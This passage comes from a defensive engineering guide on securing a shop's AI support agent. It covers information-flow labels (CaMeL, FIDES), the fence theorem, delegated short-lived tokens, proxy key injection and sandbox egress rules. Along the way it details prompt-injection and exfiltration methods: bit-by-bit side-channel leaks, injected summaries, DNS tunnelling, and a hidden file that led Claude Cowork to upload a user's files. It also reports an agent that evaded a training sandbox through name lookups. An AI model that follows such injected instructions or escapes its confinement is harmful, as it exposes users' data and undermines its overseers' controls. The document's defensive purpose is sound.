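CaMeL also has side channels, which let private information escape through the agent's visible behaviour rather than through the data it sends. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two: in one, a private value affects which steps the program takes, and in the other, an attacker triggers an error that reveals private information. The paper also discusses timing leaks, which CaMeL's implementation reduces.

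Suppose staff mark some order records with a private warning that they suspect the customer of fraud. Under the plan, the quarantined model reads the customer's email together with the order record and decides whether the email is a refund request. The agent then sends one of two standard replies, depending on the answer. A dishonest customer writes an email telling the quarantined model to answer yes only if the record contains a warning. Both replies are harmless, so they pass every check on their contents, but the customer can tell from the reply he gets whether the shop suspects him.

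That reveals one bit of information per email, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty emails could reveal a six-digit code, since they can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, possibilities. The shop can prevent this leak by never giving the quarantined model an email together with a record that the email's sender isn't allowed to see.

CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags a value with the conditions that led to it, so in this example each reply would carry the fraud warning's tag. Strict mode should close this channel, but it would also block some legitimate replies that were chosen based on private data.

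### How labels spread in FIDES

A plan written in advance suits the refund, but some tasks need the agent to decide one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model work this way and uses labels to restrict what it may do next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern, because both can keep untrusted text away from the model that plans.

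Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. Using ⊔ for this operation, a note that summarises a trusted order record and an untrusted email might have the label

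(T, {customer, staff}) ⊔ (U, {staff, accountant}) = (U, {staff}).

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with serious effects only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. Under that rule, the note above could go to a staff member but not to the customer. The shop can also set rules for each value separately, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

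Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. If the planning model reads one email from a stranger, every later decision in that conversation is untrusted and the refund tool stops working. To avoid this, FIDES replaces a piece of data with a variable name whenever showing it would change the conversation's label, but the model can still see the trusted fields.

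Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden text. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted form and record that form in the label. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among three categories carries at most about 1.6 bits, which is far too little to hold an instruction. The owner may decide to let such answers influence serious actions, but even one bit can do harm if it determines whether a refund is released.

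### What tests of FIDES found

On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks with no checks on its calls. FIDES carried out 21 without its checks and none with them. An ordinary agent with the same label checks also carried out none, so FIDES's variables mainly help by keeping the agent useful. The next table shows the share of users' tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

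| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent under the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the unprotected agent. Some of that loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably reduce the loss further, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

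The zero is more convincing than a zero from a filter, because the label check doesn't have to recognise hostile wording. But Costa and colleagues used only AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and they marked as untrusted exactly the fields those attacks could alter. They therefore assumed that whoever set up the agent had labelled every dangerous field correctly. They also left the restricted answers out of the test, the part of FIDES that the support agent would need most.

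### The fence theorem

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asks what can be proved about agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted content, even if an attacker controls much of how the model responds. Dongol compares such an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan and has the same policy check, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Dongol uses this comparison because a rule that nothing private ever reaches an outsider would stop a support agent from telling customers about their own orders.

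A leak occurs when an attacker sends the same emails to two runs of an agent that hold different private data, and can tell the runs apart by what the agent sends. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent, possibly in response to a different email. Prompt injection then doesn't let the attacker tell apart any secrets that they couldn't already tell apart by emailing the reference agent. If the shop's plan already sends delivery dates to anyone who asks, an injection that extracts a delivery date does not violate relative security.

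The fence theorem says that a policy check can guarantee this by taking away every tool that an injected instruction could call, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never giving those tools back. The proof assumes the following:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code carries it out.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the policy check.
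- An injected instruction causes a single tool call. It does not run a longer program or corrupt a value that the plan uses.
- The timing of the model's obedience follows a schedule that does not depend on private data or on the policy check's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and refused calls have no visible effect. The proof compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next.
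- Tools do not return text that an attacker chose in response to the call, as a search engine run by the attacker could.

Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the theorem, so the proof is unlikely to contain a mistake. But the guarantee applies to a real agent only if the agent meets the theorem's assumptions.

Dongol shows that an agent can leak a secret if it reads a hostile email, then reads the secret, and only then gives up its sending tool. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret is still too late if the agent remembers private data from earlier work.

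An agent that handles emails in a loop needs its tools back for each new email. If the harness restores them while the previous email is still in the model's context, an instruction in that email can make the model use them. Dongol extends the theorem to endless loops, assuming that the harness restores the tools only after clearing everything the model retains from untrusted content, and that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

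The theorem covers information leaks, so it does not rule out wrongful refunds. A fence around the refund tool would stop those, but also legitimate refunds, because the support agent has to read the email before it can refund anything. Relative security does not measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the same tools. As Dongol notes, even a policy check that refuses every call is relatively secure.

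The shop could get most of the benefit by dividing the work. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and a category. The harness then clears that model's context, and ordinary code acts on the form. An injection in the email can't make the model call a tool, but it can still make the model enter a wrong value on the form. The fence theorem doesn't cover that, so the rules on provenance have to limit the damage.

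### Knowing what to trust

All these designs depend on someone correctly sorting the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted ones. Narisetty and colleagues argue that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough, and expect real deployments to fail there. They note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its owner forgot to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then block a legitimate refund and someone would notice.

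An administrator might make this mistake with the shop's order database, labeling all of it trusted because it belongs to the shop, although customers write the delivery notes. If the support agent saves a summary of each email in the order record, the summary also needs an untrusted label, even though the shop's software wrote it. Labels on whole tables are too coarse, so the shop needs to label each field based on who can write to it.

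A sender's address can deserve more trust than the rest of the email. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate it using DMARC, a standard that lets a domain's owner tell other servers what to do with mail that fails authentication. The shop should label the address as trusted only when it passes authentication.

Trusted people can also bring in hostile text. Willison warned in his original proposal that when a user pastes text from a web page into her request, it gets the same authority as her own words. At the shop, a member of staff might paste a confusing email into the agent's instruction box and ask the agent to deal with it. The privileged model would then read the email as part of a trusted request. A separate box for pasted material, which the harness always labels untrusted, would prevent this as long as staff used it.

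### Wrong values in permitted actions

Separating data from decisions does not make the data correct. In the Dual LLM pattern, a hostile email can still make the quarantined model return a false summary. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a coworker. One of the emails tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent sends it as planned. A stricter rule could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside email.

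For the support agent, the most important values are those that control money, so the shop should take as few of them as possible from the email. The shop's policy already covers the order number and the destination of the refund, and the plan takes the price from the order record. But only the customer can report that the kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the shop has no record to check this against. The refund limits still apply, and staff can ask for a photograph when the order is expensive.

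Free text is harder to protect. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent attacks in which hostile text leads to misleading output without causing a forbidden action. A quarantined model that writes a personal reply could insult the customer or give her false advice, and the provenance tag would only show that the words came from an untrusted source. Standard replies avoid this problem but make the agent less helpful.

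### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

These designs work best when the user's request already determines the agent's actions. If a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the request specifies every action, and only the contents are unknown. If the user instead says "Do whatever Alice asks in her email", the agent has to read the email to choose its next action, which these designs are meant to prevent.

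Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of actions depended on the data. It did in 5% of the email and calendar tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked most of these, as its designers intended. As Wang and colleagues warned, benchmarks with few such tasks understate how much isolation limits what an agent can do.

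The support agent falls in between. Each email affects what happens next, but the shop can list nearly all the useful outcomes in advance. A quarantined model can choose from that list, and ordinary code can carry out the choice. A hostile email may still cause the model to choose the wrong item, so the shop should leave out any action it would not want a stranger to trigger.

The list rarely changes, so a programmer can write the ten or so lines of the plan once, for the same reasons that favour a fixed policy. Staff would answer emails that fit no item on the list. If these made up 15% of the 10,000 monthly emails, there would be 1,500 a month, or about 50 a day.

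### Adoption

It is unclear whether any mainstream harness had adopted one of these designs by late 2026, though Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. According to the comparison by Narisetty and colleagues, using Dual LLM with an existing agent requires rebuilding the agent, CaMeL requires rewriting it, and FIDES requires replacing its planner. Progent can check the calls of an unmodified agent, but it does not track where the values in those calls came from.

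A shop that buys its agent can ask the supplier whether the model that calls tools ever receives the text of a customer's email. If the supplier says no, the shop can check by sending a test email that contains an unusual word and searching that model's logged inputs for it.

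## Issuing credentials that are narrow and short-lived

Policy checks and fixed plans limit only the calls that pass through them. An attacker who hijacks the support agent with an email must go through the harness, so the refund limits still apply, and he loses access when the shop switches the agent off. But a thief with a copy of the payment key, like the contractor in the earlier example, bypasses the harness's rules and can keep using the key for months.

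In November 2026 an attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from at least 19,000 machines in ten days, according to research by the security company CloudSEK, reported in Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants*. He got in through a flaw in React, a library for building websites, although a patch had been available for almost a year. He ranked the credentials by how much money they might bring, tested which AI keys still worked, and used some victims' cloud accounts to search for more vulnerable machines. Owners who install the patch now still have to replace their keys, because a stolen key works until it expires or someone revokes it.

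The shop cannot rule out a theft like this, but it can limit what a stolen credential is worth.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's login. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, meaning that the service receiving the credential cannot tell the agent from the person. (OAuth is a family of standards that let one program use another service without the user's password.) If Maria, the shop's support manager, can refund $1,000 and export the customer list, an agent with her login can too, and the records will show that Maria did it.

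The shop could instead give the agent its own identity and permissions. The agent's actions then appear under its own name, but the records no longer show who asked for them. A shared agent can also become a confused deputy. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could ask the agent to issue one.

With delegation, the credential names both the person and the agent. The receiving service can then allow only what both of them may do. If Maria's refund limit is $1,000 and the agent's is $100, the agent can refund up to $100 on her behalf.

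Kirk (2026), in *Agents run amok*, recommends that an intermediary issue agents short-lived tokens on behalf of a real user, with a record of every grant and action. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the advice suits a personal assistant well. It suits the support agent less well overnight, when no staff are signed in. Storing Maria's login for the night would create the kind of long-lived secret Kirk warns against, so the agent should use its own identity at those times.

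Any of these arrangements can fail if the service that issues the credentials has a flaw. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes one at Docker Hub, where developers publish packaged software. An attacker could create an account, generate a token, convert the account into an organisation and name someone else as its owner. Docker Hub then reassigned the token to the new owner without asking for consent or changing the token's secret, so the attacker could act as that person. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of receiving the report on September 30, 2026, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

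### Two tokens compared

A credential's scope should name the service, the action and the record. A request that combines several services can grant more than the agent needs because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a token covers every requested action at every requested service. If the harness requests "read" and "write" for the order database and the mailbox, it gets both permissions for both services, including permission to alter orders. Separate requests for each service avoid this.

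Suppose the shop can choose between a 90-day token for all refunds and a 10-minute token for a single refund of up to $38 on order 4417. The table shows the most a thief could make the shop refund. The second row assumes the payment company would still accept refunds on 20,000 past orders, averaging $38 each.

| Where the usual limits apply | 90-day token for all refunds | 10-minute token for order 4417 |
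|---|---|---|
| The payment company enforces $100 a refund and 50 refunds a day | $100 × 50 × 90 = $450,000 | $38 |
| Only the harness enforces them | $38 × 20,000 = $760,000 | $38 |

In the second row, a thief making one request a second would finish in under six hours. In the first row, the thief would need the full 90 days, so the shop could limit the loss to about $5,000 by noticing the theft and revoking the token within a day.

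Narrow tokens do much less against an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new ones until its refunds reach the $5,000 a day that the refund limits allow. The shop therefore still needs those limits, preferably enforced where it issues the tokens.

### How quickly thieves use a key

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries to measure how quickly thieves would use them, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round, which covered 100 images, bots first used the keys for Amazon's cloud after a median of 51 seconds. They had used 93% of those keys within five minutes, so a 10-minute lifetime would have prevented at most 7% of the first uses.

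Short lifetimes would have helped more with the OpenAI keys. Bots tested the keys soon after publication, then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image was published, someone used a single key to send 143 requests in less than a day, emptying its account. The researchers speculate that thieves had been holding the tested keys for resale. A key that expired after ten minutes would have been worthless by then.

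Scope also made a difference. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used these to run a model. The bots apparently checked what a key allowed before putting effort into it.

All these keys were in public places that bots watch constantly. A contractor who steals a key from an old log file would act more slowly, so a short-lived key would probably expire before he could use it.

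### One refund with a delegated token

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. RFC 9449, usually called DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a copy of the token doesn't work without the key. The shop can combine DPoP with token exchange, which RFC 8693 (Jones et al.) defines.

The shop needs two small programs outside the harness. A token service issues tokens, and a refund service holds the payment key and accepts only those tokens. The second is necessary if the payment company has no tokens for single orders. For the kettle, the token service might issue a token with this content:

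```
issued by    the shop's token service
on behalf of Maria, support manager
acting party the support agent
valid at     the refund service
permits      one refund on order 4417, at most $38
expires      10 minutes after issue
bound to     a fingerprint of the harness's public key
```

The refund then goes through these steps:

1. Maria signs in at the start of her shift, and the harness receives a token that represents her. A field called "may_act" in that token names the support agent as allowed to act for her.
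2. The harness creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and uses it to sign messages that anyone with the public key can verify.
3. When the agent wants to refund $38, the harness sends the token service Maria's token, the agent's own token, the refund it wants permission for, and a short signed proof that it holds the private key.
4. The token service authenticates the harness, checks that both tokens are valid and that Maria's token permits the agent to act for her, and verifies the proof. It looks up the order's price, checks the refund limits and issues the new token.
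5. The harness sends the new token to the refund service with a fresh proof. This proof contains the time, the address and type of the request, and a fingerprint of the token.
6. The refund service checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, and whether it covers this service, order and amount. It also checks that the proof is recent, matches this request, and comes from the key named in the token. If everything matches, it marks the token as used and sends the refund to the payment company.
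7. The payment company checks the payment key and its own limits. It never learns about Maria or the agent.

A thief who copies the token from a log cannot complete step 6, because he lacks the private key needed to sign a proof. If the harness keeps that key in an ordinary file, malware could copy both the key and the token. Hardware that signs without releasing the key prevents the key from being copied, but someone who controls the harness can still have the hardware sign proofs while he has control. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount, so the token has to limit the amount.

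Authenticating the harness in step 4 is easy to skip because RFC 8693 leaves it to whoever sets up the service. Jones and colleagues warn that without this authentication, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. In this design, a thief with Maria's token could exchange it for refund tokens bound to his own key.

The token service can enforce the price and the daily count from its own records. To verify that the email came from the customer who placed the order, it would have to query the mail server directly, because a compromised harness could supply a false sender address.

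McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply the parts for describing an agent but no consistent way to combine them, so companies use their own conventions. The proposal has separate fields for the registered software, the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. It was an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, so the shop shouldn't assume that an outside service will understand its tokens.

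The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, deals with a narrower problem. Under authorization rules added in June 2025, a tool server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the shop's order-lookup server followed these rules, a token stolen from the mailbox connector would not work there.

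### Revoking access

Revoking a credential does not necessarily revoke the tokens obtained with it. Jones and colleagues note that token exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and whether a revocation carries over depends on the implementation. If the shop cancels Maria's login after a theft, a ten-minute refund token issued a minute earlier may work for another nine minutes. A 90-day token could work for almost another 90 days unless the refund service checks each token with the token service before accepting it.

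After a break-in, the shop should first cancel the credentials that the harness uses to request tokens. Otherwise, the attacker can replace each revoked token with a new one. The shop can then revoke the outstanding tokens and, if the attacker might have reached the refund service, replace the payment key.

Companies also need to revoke access when an agent is no longer used. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor, analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure includes agents that are still in use.

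About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program without verifying who sent the request. In a company with 100 enabled agents, that would be roughly 19. Of all the agents, 19% had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired. Arrakis has a commercial interest in these findings, and its customers may not be typical. Still, it plausibly explains that unused agents keep their access because nobody in the company owns them.

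If the shop replaces its support agent next year, the old agent's 10-minute tokens will expire by themselves, but the credential it used to request them will keep working unless the shop gives it an expiry date too. Requiring a named member of staff to renew that credential every 90 days would end a forgotten agent's access within three months.

### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

Many services don't offer short-lived tokens and accept only a long-lived key. If that key is inside the agent's sandbox, any malicious code running there can reach it. Docker describes a campaign in which malicious packages looked for AI coding agents already installed on a developer's machine and used them to search for credentials.

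A secret-injecting proxy keeps the key out of the sandbox. Programs inside the sandbox send their requests through the proxy, which runs outside it and adds the key before forwarding them to the service. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents in isolated virtual machines, works this way. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent's request carries the placeholder "proxy-managed" in place of the key. The proxy is supposed to substitute the real key only if the developer has approved the destination. DZone explains that the agent receives the service's answer without learning which key the proxy used.

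If the shop's harness had run behind such a proxy when it installed the altered version of LiteLLM, the malicious code would have found placeholders instead of keys. A proxy that replaces any key the agent supplies could also have stopped Mandiant's consultants, who gave a company's assistant their own GitHub token so that it would copy code to their account.

But the attacker can use a key without knowing it. Code inside the sandbox can send a refund request to the payment company, and the proxy will add the key as usual. The proxy prevents the attacker from stealing the key, but something else has to limit refunds. The proxy also holds all the keys, so a mistake in how it chooses destinations can expose them.

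### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found such a mistake in Docker Sandboxes. Developers can install agent kits, packaged configurations that other people write and update. When a developer approved a kit, the software recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not where the request was going, according to IT之家's *Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*.

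Endor Labs' *Docker Sandboxes vulnerability lets malicious AI agent kits steal developers' API keys* describes how an attacker could publish an honest kit, wait for approval, and then issue an update with a different destination. The proxy would send the real key to the attacker's server without asking the developer again. The attacker wouldn't need to escape from the sandbox or trick the model. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked ordinary afterwards.

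The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It first appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The flaw is an example of relying on earlier checks, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. The new version enforces a credential's approved destinations and treats the credential as missing if it has none. Docker had closed a related gap four weeks earlier. Docker (2026) told users in the release notes for version 0.51.0 that custom secrets would no longer work without a specified destination.

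Anyone who relies on such a proxy can test it with a dummy key by approving a harmless kit, changing the kit's destination to their own server, and running it again. If the dummy key arrives there, the proxy isn't enforcing its list. Developers who ran an affected version with third-party kits should consider replacing their keys, since the keys may have been exposed even if the log is clean.

### Separating the decision from the key

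In the refund example, the harness requests a refund, the token service approves or rejects it, and the refund service holds the key. Accountants call this separation of duties, which means that nobody can both request and approve a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much it helps an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer.

In Jing's design, a planner proposes an action, a policy gate made of ordinary code decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works like a single-use credential for the exact file that will run. The gate stores a checksum of the file, and the executor recomputes the checksum just before running the file.

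The tests began after the model had proposed an action, so they assume an attacker who fully controls the agent's output. They used 117 dangerous commands, disguised to evade the rules, and 54 legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of dangerous commands that each arrangement permitted and the share of legitimate tasks that it refused.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
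|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The separation of roles accounts for only part of the improvement, since the last drop came from the sandbox. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of legitimate work, because it blocked writing to places that the gate allowed. The shop would have a similar problem if its token service approved refunds of up to $100 but the payment company capped them at $80.

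The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted. The similar totals are weaker support than they seem. The study is also one researcher's work on a single computer, and it leaves out attacks through compromised software packages.

For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to require approval before any dangerous action and asked them to judge a smaller sample of cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra all of them. In both experiments, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. The models would have done better with a real person answering. They also interfered less with legitimate work than the full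 design did. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30 legitimate tasks, and the other two models carried out all of theirs.

The experiments also exposed faults that design reviews had missed. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action rather than the file itself, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. With the executor checking the file, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering and forgery attempts, up from 61.3%. Another version let an attacker use the same approval twice.

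Single-use credentials also depend on reliable records of which ones a service has already accepted. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 31.32% of the records disappeared. Locking the file during each write eliminated the loss but made writing about 4.5 times slower. In the shop's refund service, a lost record could let a thief reuse a token, so the service should record each token as used before it sends the money.

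The shop can run similar tests with a dummy order. It should try to use a refund token twice, raise the amount after the token service has approved it, and present the token from another computer without the private key. The refund service should refuse all three.

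## Confining the agent's files, processes and network traffic

Suppose some of the shop's business customers attach spreadsheets that list dozens of damaged items. To let the support agent read them, the shop adds a fourth tool, which runs short Python programs that the model writes. The policy check can refuse a $101 refund because the amount is one of the call's arguments, but it can do much less with a call to run a program. The program might add up a column of prices, but it might also read every file on the machine or send the customer list to a stranger, which none of the agent's other tools can do.

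The operating system can restrict every program in a sandbox, however it started. Having the harness check commands before they run is not enough, because attackers often use a permitted tool to start a forbidden one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, explains that the harness cannot monitor a command once the command launches another program.

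Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant with two open-source frameworks and attacked both versions. It hijacked the assistant's code tool to steal credential files from a folder that someone might share with the tool by mistake, and an access token for the assistant's cloud account.

Even without a code tool, an agent that can write files may be able to run code, because another program may later execute what it wrote. A malicious package in the harness can run code without involving the model. The shop should therefore confine the harness as well as the code tool.

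### Four kinds of sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and devices. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the code inside uses the host's kernel or has its own. A virtual machine has its own, and a program called a hypervisor gives it simulated hardware to run on.

| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost | What it survives | What can defeat it |
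|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, which limits the files and addresses a program may use | The kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | Very little delay | Programs that try to go outside the rules | A kernel flaw, or a rule that allows too much |
| Container, which gives programs their own view of files and processes | The kernel | A short start-up | Programs that damage files inside the container | A kernel flaw, or a host folder shared by mistake |
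| Small virtual machine, with few simulated devices | The hypervisor and the physical hardware | Start-up time and memory for a second kernel | Most flaws in the kernel inside it | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |
| Full virtual machine, with many simulated devices | The same as a small one | A full boot and more memory | The same as a small one | The same, with more devices that might have flaws |

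Red Hat (2026) compared two of these protections by running the same coding agent in a small virtual machine, in a sandbox that enforced rules on files and network addresses, and in that sandbox inside the virtual machine. The testers ran the hostile commands themselves instead of trying to trick the model, so the results show what happens after prompt injection has succeeded.

| Setup | Attempt to send secrets to an outsider | Attack on a known kernel flaw |
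|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine only | Secrets leaked | Contained |
| Rule-based sandbox only | Blocked | Changed a file that another container used |
| Both | Blocked | Contained |

The virtual machine did not filter network traffic, so the attack sent the secrets out over an ordinary connection. The rule-based sandbox relied on the host's kernel, which had the flaw. That flaw had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it. The test shows that the two protections cover different failures, but it does not measure how often either would fail in practice, because Red Hat sells one of the two products and chose one attack that suited each.

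A virtual machine may not contain a model that is good at hacking. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough, partly because even a simulated display gives the model something else to attack. A small virtual machine has fewer simulated devices, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

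Virtual machines can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes running the company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a full virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent. An operating-system sandbox, however, can reduce interruptions. Anthropic's coding agent asked for permission 84% less often after the company added one.

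The shop can divide its agent in the same way. The harness runs outside the virtual machine and holds the credentials, while the code tool runs inside it with one customer's attached spreadsheet and no credentials. The harness should treat the code tool's output as untrusted, because the customer wrote the spreadsheet.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for agents that run code. Each one closes a different route to harm.

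| Control | Route it closes | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections to unlisted network destinations | Sending data out, or letting an attacker control the machine remotely | A spreadsheet makes the code tool send other files to a stranger |
| Block writes outside the agent's working folder | Planting code that runs later, or redirecting other programs to an attacker's server | The code tool replaces the Python program that the harness uses |
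| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Changing the agent's instructions, or adding commands that run outside the sandbox | The code tool adds a new tool server to the harness's settings |

The third control is necessary because many agents keep their settings in the working folder, where the second control lets them write. NVIDIA advises that nobody should be able to approve a change to these settings through the agent, so a person has to edit the file directly. GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code, found a related mistake in its own sandbox, whose settings file was in a folder that the agent could write to (*Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*). Changing the file would not have affected a sandbox that was already running.

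NVIDIA arranges its permissions in tiers. An organisation first forbids access to critical files, and no user can override that. The agent may then read and write freely in its working folder, apart from the configuration files, and perform a few listed operations elsewhere. The sandbox refuses everything else unless a person approves that case. The shop's support agent works at night, when nobody is available to approve exceptions, so its sandbox should refuse everything in the last tier.

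NVIDIA based these controls on attacks it had observed and says they stop simple techniques. For stronger protection, it recommends using a separate kernel, limiting what the agent can read, injecting secrets through proxies, and regularly replacing the sandbox so that code and secrets do not accumulate there.

### Four failures that testers kept finding

In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described six months of tests on agents ranging from coding tools to assistants that run all day. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers typically found the same failures:

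- The agent answered people who had no reason to use it. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing connections.
- It could read secrets in plain text.

NVIDIA did not publish how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so the list does not show which failure is most common across the industry. It does give some evidence that egress control hinders attackers. Where an agent's connections were tightly restricted, the testers could not control its machine directly and had to work through the agent's conversation. This made their attacks slower and less reliable, because the agent sometimes refused and they had to start again.

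Attackers could still often obtain secrets by gradually persuading the agent to print them in the chat. A network rule does not stop this, because the chat is a permitted channel. The support agent's email replies are a similar channel, which is another reason to keep keys where neither the model nor the code tool can read them.

### Egress rules for the support agent

The shop needs separate rules for the code tool and the harness:

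```
CODE TOOL
    REFUSE every connection and every lookup of an internet name

HARNESS
    ALLOW order database    to read orders
    ALLOW token service     to request a refund token
    ALLOW refund service    to present a refund token
    ALLOW mail server       to fetch support mail, and to send one reply
                            of at most 2,000 characters to each email
    ALLOW model supplier    to run the model, using the shop's own key
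    REFUSE everything else, and alert a member of staff
```

The code tool receives the attachment from the harness and returns its result to it, so the tool needs no network access. It also doesn't need to download software packages, because the shop can preinstall the ones it has reviewed. The harness no longer needs to contact the payment company, since only the refund service does that.

The ban on name lookups closes an easily overlooked route to the outside. Before a program connects to a website, it requests the site's address from a name server. That request can carry data to an outsider even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. NVIDIA recommends restricting these lookups to designated servers. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent used the name system to reach an outside chatbot.

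The mail server has to enforce the limits on replies, because a malicious package in the harness could ignore any limit set there. Even with these limits, an attacker can write to the shop and have the package put stolen data in the reply. If each customer's details take 100 characters, one reply can hold the details of 20 customers. Stealing the details behind 20,000 past orders, each from a different customer, would take 1,000 emails. The shop normally receives about 333 a day, so staff would have a good chance of noticing.

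### An allowed service on which the attacker has an account

Traffic to the model supplier is harder to restrict because an attacker can open an account there too. Anthropic learned of this problem from an outside report about Claude Cowork. The agent needed to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of allowed destinations.

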